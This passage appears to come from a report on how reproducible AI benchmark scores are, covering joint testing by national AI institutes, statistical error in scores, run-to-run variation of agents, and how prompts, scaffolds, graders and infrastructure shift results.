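### Settings and faults in the hacking tests

For the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. Each model made ten attempts at every task. The three participants first ran a baseline to make sure their set-ups were consistent, then divided the work, each varying different settings. The exercise was therefore better suited to comparing settings than testers.

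Most settings made little difference. A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, even though one model had often run out of tokens. Raising the temperature lowered one model's success rate and left the other's unchanged. (The affected model is Model E in the full report but Model F in the summary.) In the fraud and leakage tests, Korea tried eleven temperatures on one agent and found no significant difference.

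These results seem to contradict the pilot, where prompting appeared to make a difference of up to 9 points. Some of the changes were mild, which partly explains the discrepancy. When the institutes removed an agent's Python tool, they left Python on the machine, so the agents ran it from the command line. On Intercode, this made one model use 13 times as many tokens as before and the other 120 times as many. A tester with a small token budget might well have recorded a much larger drop in the score.

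A finding of "no significant effect" also does not rule out effects large enough to matter to a regulator. On Intercode, Model E's average success rate fell from 67.5% to 62.0% when the prompt asked for more explicit reasoning. Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% when the prompt included a worked example. These drops could be due to chance, but if they are real, differences of more than 5 points would change whether some models meet a threshold.

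The choice of benchmark affected scores far more than any setting did. With the baseline prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F in 56.5% and 8.2%. Both benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag puzzles, so a report could describe either as a test of hacking ability. They ranked the models in the same order, but each model scored more than six times as high on Intercode as on Cybench. A law that required safeguards above a score of 50% would apply to both models if it named Intercode and to neither if it named Cybench.

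Faults in the test environment were another source of error. The institutes searched the Intercode records for signs of faults, such as time-outs and missing files, and found them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Model F failed in a little under half of its attempts, so the faults affected up to about 17% of all its attempts. The instructions for one task said to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed every attempt at another task, which required a file that the virtual machine could not download from the internet, although the file opened normally in a web browser.

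An agent that meets a fault may still reach the flag another way, or may fail for an unrelated reason. UK AISI therefore concludes only that the faults may have caused success rates to be underestimated. Many of the faults depend on the tester's own computers, which makes scores harder to reproduce. Two institutes with the same benchmark, prompt and budget could get different scores because one blocks internet access.

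### Singapore and Korea build separate tests

Singapore's and South Korea's institutes checked reproducibility more directly, outside the Network's joint exercises. They agreed on a set of office tasks and grading criteria, then each built its own software to run the tests. In one task, an agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes include the possibility that the agent's company will sue the other, which only colleagues should learn about. Agents pass if they do the work correctly and handle the sensitive information safely.

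Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reported results for three models in January. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round in June, which used revised tasks and a different set of models. The letters in the table therefore refer to different models in January and June.

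| Share of runs | Tester | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: fully correct and safe | Singapore | 39% | 14% | 2% |
| | Korea | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| June, tasks from Singapore: fully correct | Singapore | 38% | 58% | 50% |
| | Korea | 42% | 35% | 43% |
| June, tasks from Singapore: fully correct and safe | Singapore | 17% | 58% | 23% |
| | Korea | 15% | 35% | 27% |

In January, the institutes ranked the models in the same order but gave them very different scores. Singapore's score for Model A was almost five times Korea's, which Singapore AISI attributes to differences in the set-up and the scaffold. A buyer choosing between the three models would have made the same decision with either institute's results, but a regulator would have got very different estimates of how often Model A mishandles a task.

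In June, even the ranking of the models differed between the two institutes on some measures. On the tasks Singapore designed, Model B was fully correct most often in Singapore's runs and least often in Korea's. Each figure rests on only 60 runs of six tasks, so chance could explain the order of Korea's three scores, but it is less likely to explain the 23-point gap between the two institutes' results for Model B. The rankings agreed more when an agent also had to be safe, because Model B was well ahead on safety in both countries.

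Both institutes used the same LLM judge and criteria in June, so the differences came mainly from how they ran the agents. An LLM played the user the agent was helping. In Korea the agent had to call a tool to ask this user a question, while in Singapore the scaffold passed messages between the two. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages, and one step can contain several messages.

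Some of the gap arose because Singapore left out runs that had hit its limit, 17 of the 180 on the tasks from Korea, while Korea had no such runs. On those tasks, Singapore reported that Model A was fully correct and safe in 12 of 56 runs, or 21.4%, and Korea reported 12 of 60, or 20.0%. If Singapore had counted the unfinished runs as failures, both results would have been 20.0%. For Model B, the same change would have cut the gap from 4.7 points to 1.7.

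Matching scores can also be misleading. In January, the institutes got similar results when they tested whether Model C handled data safely. It met 64% of the safety criteria in Singapore's runs and 60% in Korea's. But these percentages leave out criteria that never came into play, such as a rule about the content of an email that the agent failed to send. This removed 26% of the safety criteria in Singapore's runs and 82% in Korea's, where the model mostly failed to get far enough into the tasks to do any harm. Singapore's figure therefore rested on 293 judgements and Korea's on 47.

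### What a margin between testers would require

The joint AI exercises do not provide a general figure for how large a difference between two testers' scores must be to be meaningful. Laboratories that follow ISO 5725 get such a figure from a dedicated study, in which typically 8 to 15 of them independently measure the same samples by one written method. The samples cover the range of values the method is meant to measure. In the AI exercises, at most three institutes ran the same test, on one to three models.

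The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) states that the main aim of the agent exercise was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. The participants talked to one another throughout and corrected errors as they found them, which is a good way to learn why scores differ but a poor way to estimate how much they would differ between testers who never speak, such as two competing developers. On GSM8K, for example, the institutes' scores were 6.5 points apart before they conferred and 1.6 points apart afterwards.

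The agent exercises kept the models anonymous, so outside testers cannot repeat the measurements on them. The models in the Network's hacking tests were much weaker than today's, and UK AISI warns that a token limit that made no difference to them could limit a more capable model's performance. In its account of the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, UK AISI lists more written guidance as the next step, especially on testing agents, and does not mention another joint exercise.

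## Chance variation in scores

Scores vary by chance even when a single tester follows the same protocol each time. A regulator needs to know how large this variation is before drawing conclusions from a difference between two scores.

Some of the chance variation in scores comes from the choice of test items. A benchmark of 500 programming tasks is one selection from the many similar tasks its designers could have used, and another selection would be a little easier or harder for a given model. Rerunning the same 500 tasks can't reveal this variation.

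The model's output varies too. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the output is identical every time.

Even at temperature zero, a model's output often varies between runs, because computers round numbers and so the order of addition matters. A computer that kept only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would leave it at 100. If it added the two 0.4s first and then added 100, it would round 100.8 to 101. AI companies' servers process users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the causes of the variation, along with the scheduling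 of work on the chips. Results can also depend on who hosts the model. Before testing a downloadable model, the non-profit METR has to find a company that runs it stably and correctly, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

These tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a model that attempted the same programming task twice at temperature zero. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run planned to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source code. The first run looked in one file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

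### The standard error

If a model solves a share *p* of *n* unrelated items, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If a model solves half of 40 agent tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or about 7.9 points, and the interval runs from about 35% to 65%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, so the tester would need 160 to bring it down to about 4 points.

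The invented example of institutes P and Q left out chance variation. With 200 tasks, P's score of 56% for model Y has a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 63%, so even P's result is compatible with a true success rate just under the 50% line.

The formula wrongly gives an error of zero when a model always succeeds or always fails. A model that refuses all 100 harmful requests in a safety evaluation might still comply with the next one. By a common rule of thumb, the upper limit of the 95% interval after *n* requests without a failure is 3/*n*, so this model's true failure rate could be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 requests without a failure. For capability, METR (2026) similarly estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length to find out which tasks a model completes 99% of the time. Those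 tasks would have to be nearly free of faults, because a perfect model would score only 98% if 2% of them were broken.

Many published scores come without an estimate of error. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. The errors that are reported may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too low. If so, a reported standard error of 1.8 points should be between 3 and 4.5 points.

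### Related items and repeated runs

Treating related questions as independent makes the standard error too small. Suppose the 500 questions come in groups of five, with each group about one reading passage. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the five answers carry less information than five answers about different passages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.1 points, as if the test had only 167 independent questions. Adding new passages would reduce the error much more than adding questions about the existing ones.

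Results from repeated runs of the same item are also correlated. In METR's tests, a GPT-5 agent attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a test has 40 such tasks and the agent has a 50% chance of success on each task in the mixed group. The standard error then depends on the number of runs and on what the tester wants to know.

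| Runs of each task | Error as a measure of ability on tasks of this kind | Error as a measure of ability on these 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 6.5 | 0 |

Extra runs quickly show how well the agent does on these 40 tasks, but they reveal little about how it would do on others, because the 40 may happen to include too many that the agent always solves. A tester who treated the 240 attempts in six runs as 240 separate tasks would report an error of 3.2 points instead of the correct 6.7. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for comparing evaluation results, warns against this mistake.

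### Accuracy on the given questions and on others like them

The distinction between the table's last two columns is central to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026; NIST AI 800-3). The paper calls accuracy on the given questions *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy on all similar questions *generalized accuracy*. It compares ways of estimating both, using 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages).

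The simple formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A regulator could correctly say that one model in such a pair did better on the test and still lack good evidence that it was better at science questions in general.

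The publication also tries out generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that other fields have long used. The method estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, the chance *p* of a correct answer follows

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. The method treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, so it can estimate how the model would do on questions outside the benchmark.

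On the NIST data, this method gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to plain averages, with narrower intervals. But it requires more assumptions, and a tester can check only some of them. Any method that generalizes beyond the benchmark assumes that the questions are a fair sample of some larger population, which is doubtful. METR, for instance, mostly builds tasks that current models fail but might manage in a year or two.

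A tester can also use the method to decide whether to add questions or runs. The models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, the models' answers to the table problems were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but their results varied more from question to question. Adding questions would therefore do most to make the table score more precise, while repeated runs would help more with the logic score. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty estimates had little relation to the question writers' labels, so a benchmark that its designers call "expert level" may not be especially hard for a model.

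### Comparing two models on the same items

If model A solves 400 of 500 items and model B solves 410, B leads by 2 percentage points. If the models had faced different items, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, so chance could easily explain B's lead.

If both models faced the same items, a tester can compare them item by item. If both solved the same 398 items, A alone solved 2 more, and B alone solved 12 more, the standard error of the difference is only 0.7 points, because an unusually easy or hard set of items would have affected both models alike. B's lead is then unlikely to be luck. But if A alone had solved 70 items and B alone 80, the standard error would be 2.4 points, and comparing item by item would barely have reduced it. Both cases give the same totals, so outsiders can't tell them apart when developers publish only totals. Miller therefore wants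 reports to include the paired differences and their standard errors.

Real models fall between these extremes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference was close to *p*(1 − *p*), half of what it would be if the two models had answered separate items.

This makes it possible to work out how many items a tester needs to detect a real difference of 2 points. The standard calculation is

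number of items = 7.85 × variance/difference²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The results for models that score around 80% are as follows.

| Design | Variance of the difference | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different items for each model, one run | 0.32 | about 6,300 |
| Same items, one run | 0.16 | about 3,100 |
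| Same items, ten runs each | 0.045 | about 880 |

The last row uses Wang's result for MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. Once the models are given the same questions, at least four-fifths of the remaining variance typically comes from each model giving different answers on different runs. Averaging over runs reduces this variance, but it helps less on other benchmarks.

SWE-Bench Verified has 500 items. A tester who runs each model once on all of them can reliably detect a difference of about 5 points between models that score around 80%, but cannot reliably rank models that are 1 or 2 points apart. Even a smaller benchmark is enough to detect a gap as wide as the one between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the US centre's hacking test.

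### How much agents vary from run to run

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation by running three open models on all 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, ten times in each combination of two scaffolds and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. One model, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% on one of the scaffolds, but a developer who ran it once could have reported a score as low as 28.8% or as high as 32.4%.

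Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who chose it to get steadier results would have measured a much weaker agent instead. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce the spread.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These requirements are much easier to meet than the thousands of items in the table, but they apply only to benchmark accuracy, with the 500 tasks held fixed. DeepSWE-preview's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs, whereas the standard error formula gives 2.1 points for a single run. Most of the uncertainty about how well this agent repairs software in general therefore came from the choice of tasks.

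Because results vary between attempts, a score also depends on whether an agent must solve a task once or every time. On the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure is probably the most relevant for a regulator worried about hackers, who can try again, while a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised should look at the 15.5%.

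More capable models are not necessarily more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the developer allowed it. The tasks came from GAIA, a 165-task test for general assistants, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. They used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

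They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The researchers' overall measure of reliability, which also covers robustness to changes such as rewording and how well an agent predicts its own failures, improved only slightly over the two years. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, so it can't show that this holds for agents in general.

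An average score hides these differences. Princeton researchers wrote in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each time. Scores on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

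### Errors that more items would not remove

Adding more items or runs reduces only chance error. If a fault lowers a score by 3 points, a test with 50,000 items will give a very precise number that is still 3 points too low.

The computers that agents work on can cause such an error. Anthropic found that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut down a task as soon as the agent exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's allowed brief excesses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

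Part of this gap came from crashes. As the limits rose to three times the recommended resources, the share of attempts that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The score barely changed, because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose faster than the crash rate fell. The agent could use methods that need more resources, such as installing large software packages, so it was in effect taking an easier test. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, raising the memory limit fivefold added only 1.5 points.

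Anthropic has also noticed that success rates change with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly when it is busy, but it has not measured the effect. Adding items to the same session would not remove this error, but running the test on several days would average some of it out. The company recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Even that threshold is lenient for a benchmark with 89 tasks, because Wang's rule gives a standard error of 5.3 points for the difference between two models that are each run once and solve about half the tasks. Terminal-Bench's developers have since used Anthropic's method to set the resource limits for version 4.0, which has fewer time-outs and errors than version 3.0.

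Faulty tasks can also distort scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking. The defects therefore mattered much more for judging agents against a fixed threshold than for comparing developers.

### The uncertainty in METR's time horizons

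METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert needs. It fits a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and a β of 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

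METR calculates a confidence interval by drawing many random samples from its results and refitting the curve to each one. For each sample, it randomly chooses families of related tasks, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task. The interval therefore accounts for the clustering of related tasks, the choice of tasks and the variation between runs.

Adding tasks clearly reduced the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the model's estimated horizon changed only from 4.8 to 5.3 hours, but the interval shrank from 1.8–21 hours to 2.8–12 hours.

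Stronger models soon exceeded the range that the new tasks could measure reliably. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a reported interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks takes a human longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of that interval is an extrapolation. A law that set a limit at 24 hours could not be applied to this model with any confidence. The interval also applies only to the early version. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the later version given to outside organisations as much stronger.

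METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual horizons, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But a few tasks can change a model's horizon a lot. When METR (2026) left out the 15% of its tasks that are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of those public tasks.

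Other errors would remain no matter how many tasks METR added. It has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. About one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four, and the tasks that look longest are probably the most overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% drop. More timed attempts by human experts would reduce this error.

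A model's estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the curve METR fits. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks, which flattens the curve. When METR changed those failures to successes, the curve became steeper and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Older models are generally less sensitive to the choice of curve, so the choice also affects how much progress METR finds between generations.

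## How prompts, scaffolds and graders change a score

METR's choice of curve is one of many on which two careful testers could differ. Others include the wording of the prompt, the scaffold, the grader and the method for combining repeated attempts. Often no option is clearly right.

A testing choice that shifts every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking, as with the token budgets of institutes P and Q. But if a choice lowers one model's score by 10 points and leaves another's unchanged, it can reverse their order, and no standard correction will make the scores comparable.

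Published comparisons often mix scores from different test setups. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. The developers reran the rival models under one setup in only 8 of them. In 22, they copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports.

### The wording and format of the prompt

In 2023, trivial changes to a prompt could greatly change a model's score. For *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only details such as spacing, punctuation, capital letters and whether letters or Roman numerals labelled the options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and in the most extreme case the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B changed by 76 points.

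A prompt format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, it trailed by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so two testers using different formats could each have reported a clear winner and named different models.

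Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by taking whichever permitted answer the model gave the highest probability, rather than by reading a written answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such rigid grading causes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompts. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points between prompts. When an LLM judge graded the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

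The rankings of four open models also became steadier across prompts. The average correlation between the rankings from different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions also worked, giving results about as stable as the LLM judge's.

Hua and colleagues' case is weaker for hard questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the judge raised the correlation between the four models' rankings only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. Across the prompts, the model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. The prompts still changed which hard questions the model got right, though the gains and losses largely cancelled out in its average score.

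Stronger models seem less sensitive to changes in prompt and temperature. Epoch AI compared four software packages that testers use to run GPQA-Diamond. Each used a different prompt, and the default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, average scores fell between 74% and 80%, but the benchmark has only 198 questions, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

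*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a similar result on 1,037 questions from practice tests for American law school admission. Eight models answered them with no special prompt, with a prompt casting the model as an expert, or with instructions on format. The choice of prompt had no significant overall effect on any model, and the leading models stayed between 97% and 99%. Scores that high leave little room for a prompt to raise them, though one could still have lowered them. The smaller models' results were too variable to rule out an effect large enough to matter.

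*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the choice of prompt still changed the ranking of several newer small models. However, it limited each response to 256 tokens, which is very short for models that reason at length before they answer. Some of the effect may come from prompts that led models to run out of tokens.

Turning a multiple-choice question into an open one is a bigger change than rewording it. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same safety questions in both forms. Without answer options, the models looked 4.8 points safer on a test of social bias and 19.6 points safer on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. On general knowledge, they scored 9.2 points lower. The grader changed too, because a program can read a chosen letter but a free-text answer needed an LLM judge.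 The gaps therefore come from the whole protocol and don't show that the models became safer.

### Worked examples and answer extraction

A tester can put worked examples in the prompt to show the model what kind of answer to give. Models trained to follow instructions need such examples less than older models did. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes the independent firm's tests of leading models, rules out examples because the firm wants to measure how well a model follows instructions without them.

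Worked examples may help one model more than another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports results on 15 retail customer-service tasks from τ-bench. In a standard scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved one more task than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. With worked examples, the gap grew to three tasks. Chance alone could change a score by about two tasks, so this is only a hint that examples might widen a gap.

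Test items can also end up among the examples. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had to discard their results from an agent that came with τ-bench because the agent's examples included items from the benchmark.

Answer extraction still goes wrong, as it did in the institutes' GSM8K exercise. In February 2026, METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained a space or a line break. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents received conflicting instructions on AssistantBench, a test of web research. If agents couldn't find the information, the benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank, while the scaffold's were to fill it in and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer.

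Errors like these can change how models rank, because models write their answers differently. A parser built to read a single letter works for a model that ends its response with "B", but may mark a correct answer wrong when a model ends with a full sentence.

Published scores rarely come with enough detail to explain why they differ. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 5,079 results on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, from eight organisations. Only 104, about 2%, came with the minimum information needed to reproduce them. For Llama 3.2, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact 61.8%. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether the prompt, the parser or something else caused the difference.

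Even the software interface used to connect to a model can change its score. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports that its model scores 23 points higher on τ-bench through the company's own interface than through the standard one that many testers use for every model. Using the same interface for every model may therefore put some at a disadvantage.

### Different versions of one benchmark

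Two testers may use the same benchmark name for different sets of tasks. OpenAI ran two of its models on 477 of SWE-Bench Verified's 500 tasks because it had infrastructure trouble with the rest. A model that solves 350 of the 477 scores 73.4%, but it would score 70% if the tester counted the 23 missing tasks as failures. Kapoor and colleagues used a 50-task version, which is cheaper to run but gives a less precise score.

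Removing faulty items changes scores too. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, cite an audit that found problems in more than a quarter of SWE-Bench Verified's tasks. Leaving out those tasks raised the average score by 9.9% and changed the ranking, whereas the repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 hardly changed its ranking. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from another group, are also broken.

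Benchmark developers can rerun old models on a new version of a benchmark to see how much the results change. When METR introduced new tasks and new testing software in January 2026, it did this for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new time horizons fell within the old confidence intervals, which were wide. Some of the other models were no longer publicly available. A regulator who had based a threshold on one of those models could not find the equivalent score on the new version.

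### Scaffolds and tools

A scaffold gives an agent tools and memory, and may also check its answer before the agent submits it. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Verified by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. The first, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The second uses the same model as a planner that divides up the task, an actor that does the work and a rater that reviews it. In the third, the model writes a full plan before it starts.

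The table gives approximate scores for two of the models on GAIA's harder questions.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, leaving out runs hit by a connection fault | 56% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, counting those runs as failures | 56% | 70% |

GPT-5.5 led by 20 points in ReAct. In the other scaffold, which model led depended on how the tester treated runs that failed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. The ReAct agents also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the effect isn't due to the scaffold's structure alone. Starace ran all the models with their reasoning modes off, which may have made the scaffold's structure more useful than it normally is.

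Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger experiment with nine models, nine benchmarks and 21,730 runs. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Using either scaffold for all the models would have favoured one company. On two other benchmarks, scaffolds built for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons.

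METR (2026), by contrast, found that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's scaffold was significantly better or worse than METR's own. It measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in METR's ReAct scaffold. It also compared GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step. When METR randomly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

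One likely reason is that companies design their scaffolds for work with a human user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present. METR's time horizon estimates are also imprecise, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The finding makes it less likely that METR's simple scaffolds seriously understate what these two models can do, but it doesn't show that any reasonable scaffold is good enough.

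The effect of scaffolds may be shrinking on some benchmarks as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists SWE-bench scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The range may have narrowed partly because strong models have fewer solvable tasks left to gain on the benchmark. In Starace's experiment, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier questions fell from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, it was 26 points for Haiku and 28 for Opus.

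On the public SWE-Bench Verified leaderboard, where each team chooses its own scaffold, Liu and colleagues found that scores for the same model typically differed by 15.6 points between scaffolds, while the top 30 entries were only 8.8 points apart. One scaffold could beat another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lose to it with GPT-4o. This isn't a controlled comparison, because some teams worked harder than others or tuned their scaffold to a particular model.

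*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) removes most of that problem by running seven scaffolds with each of three models on the same 350 tasks. One scaffold was best for all three models, but some of the others ranked differently depending on the model. The software that connects a scaffold to the benchmark can also change the score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a case from this benchmark in which a scaffold scored 19.1% with minimal connecting software and 73.4% with the full version.

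Changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without changing its score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. It solved six of these only in one scaffold and six only in the other.

More tasks can't make up for using a single scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, explain why with a formula for the reliability of a ranking, which runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models reaches

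*M*/(*M* + *S*/*k*)

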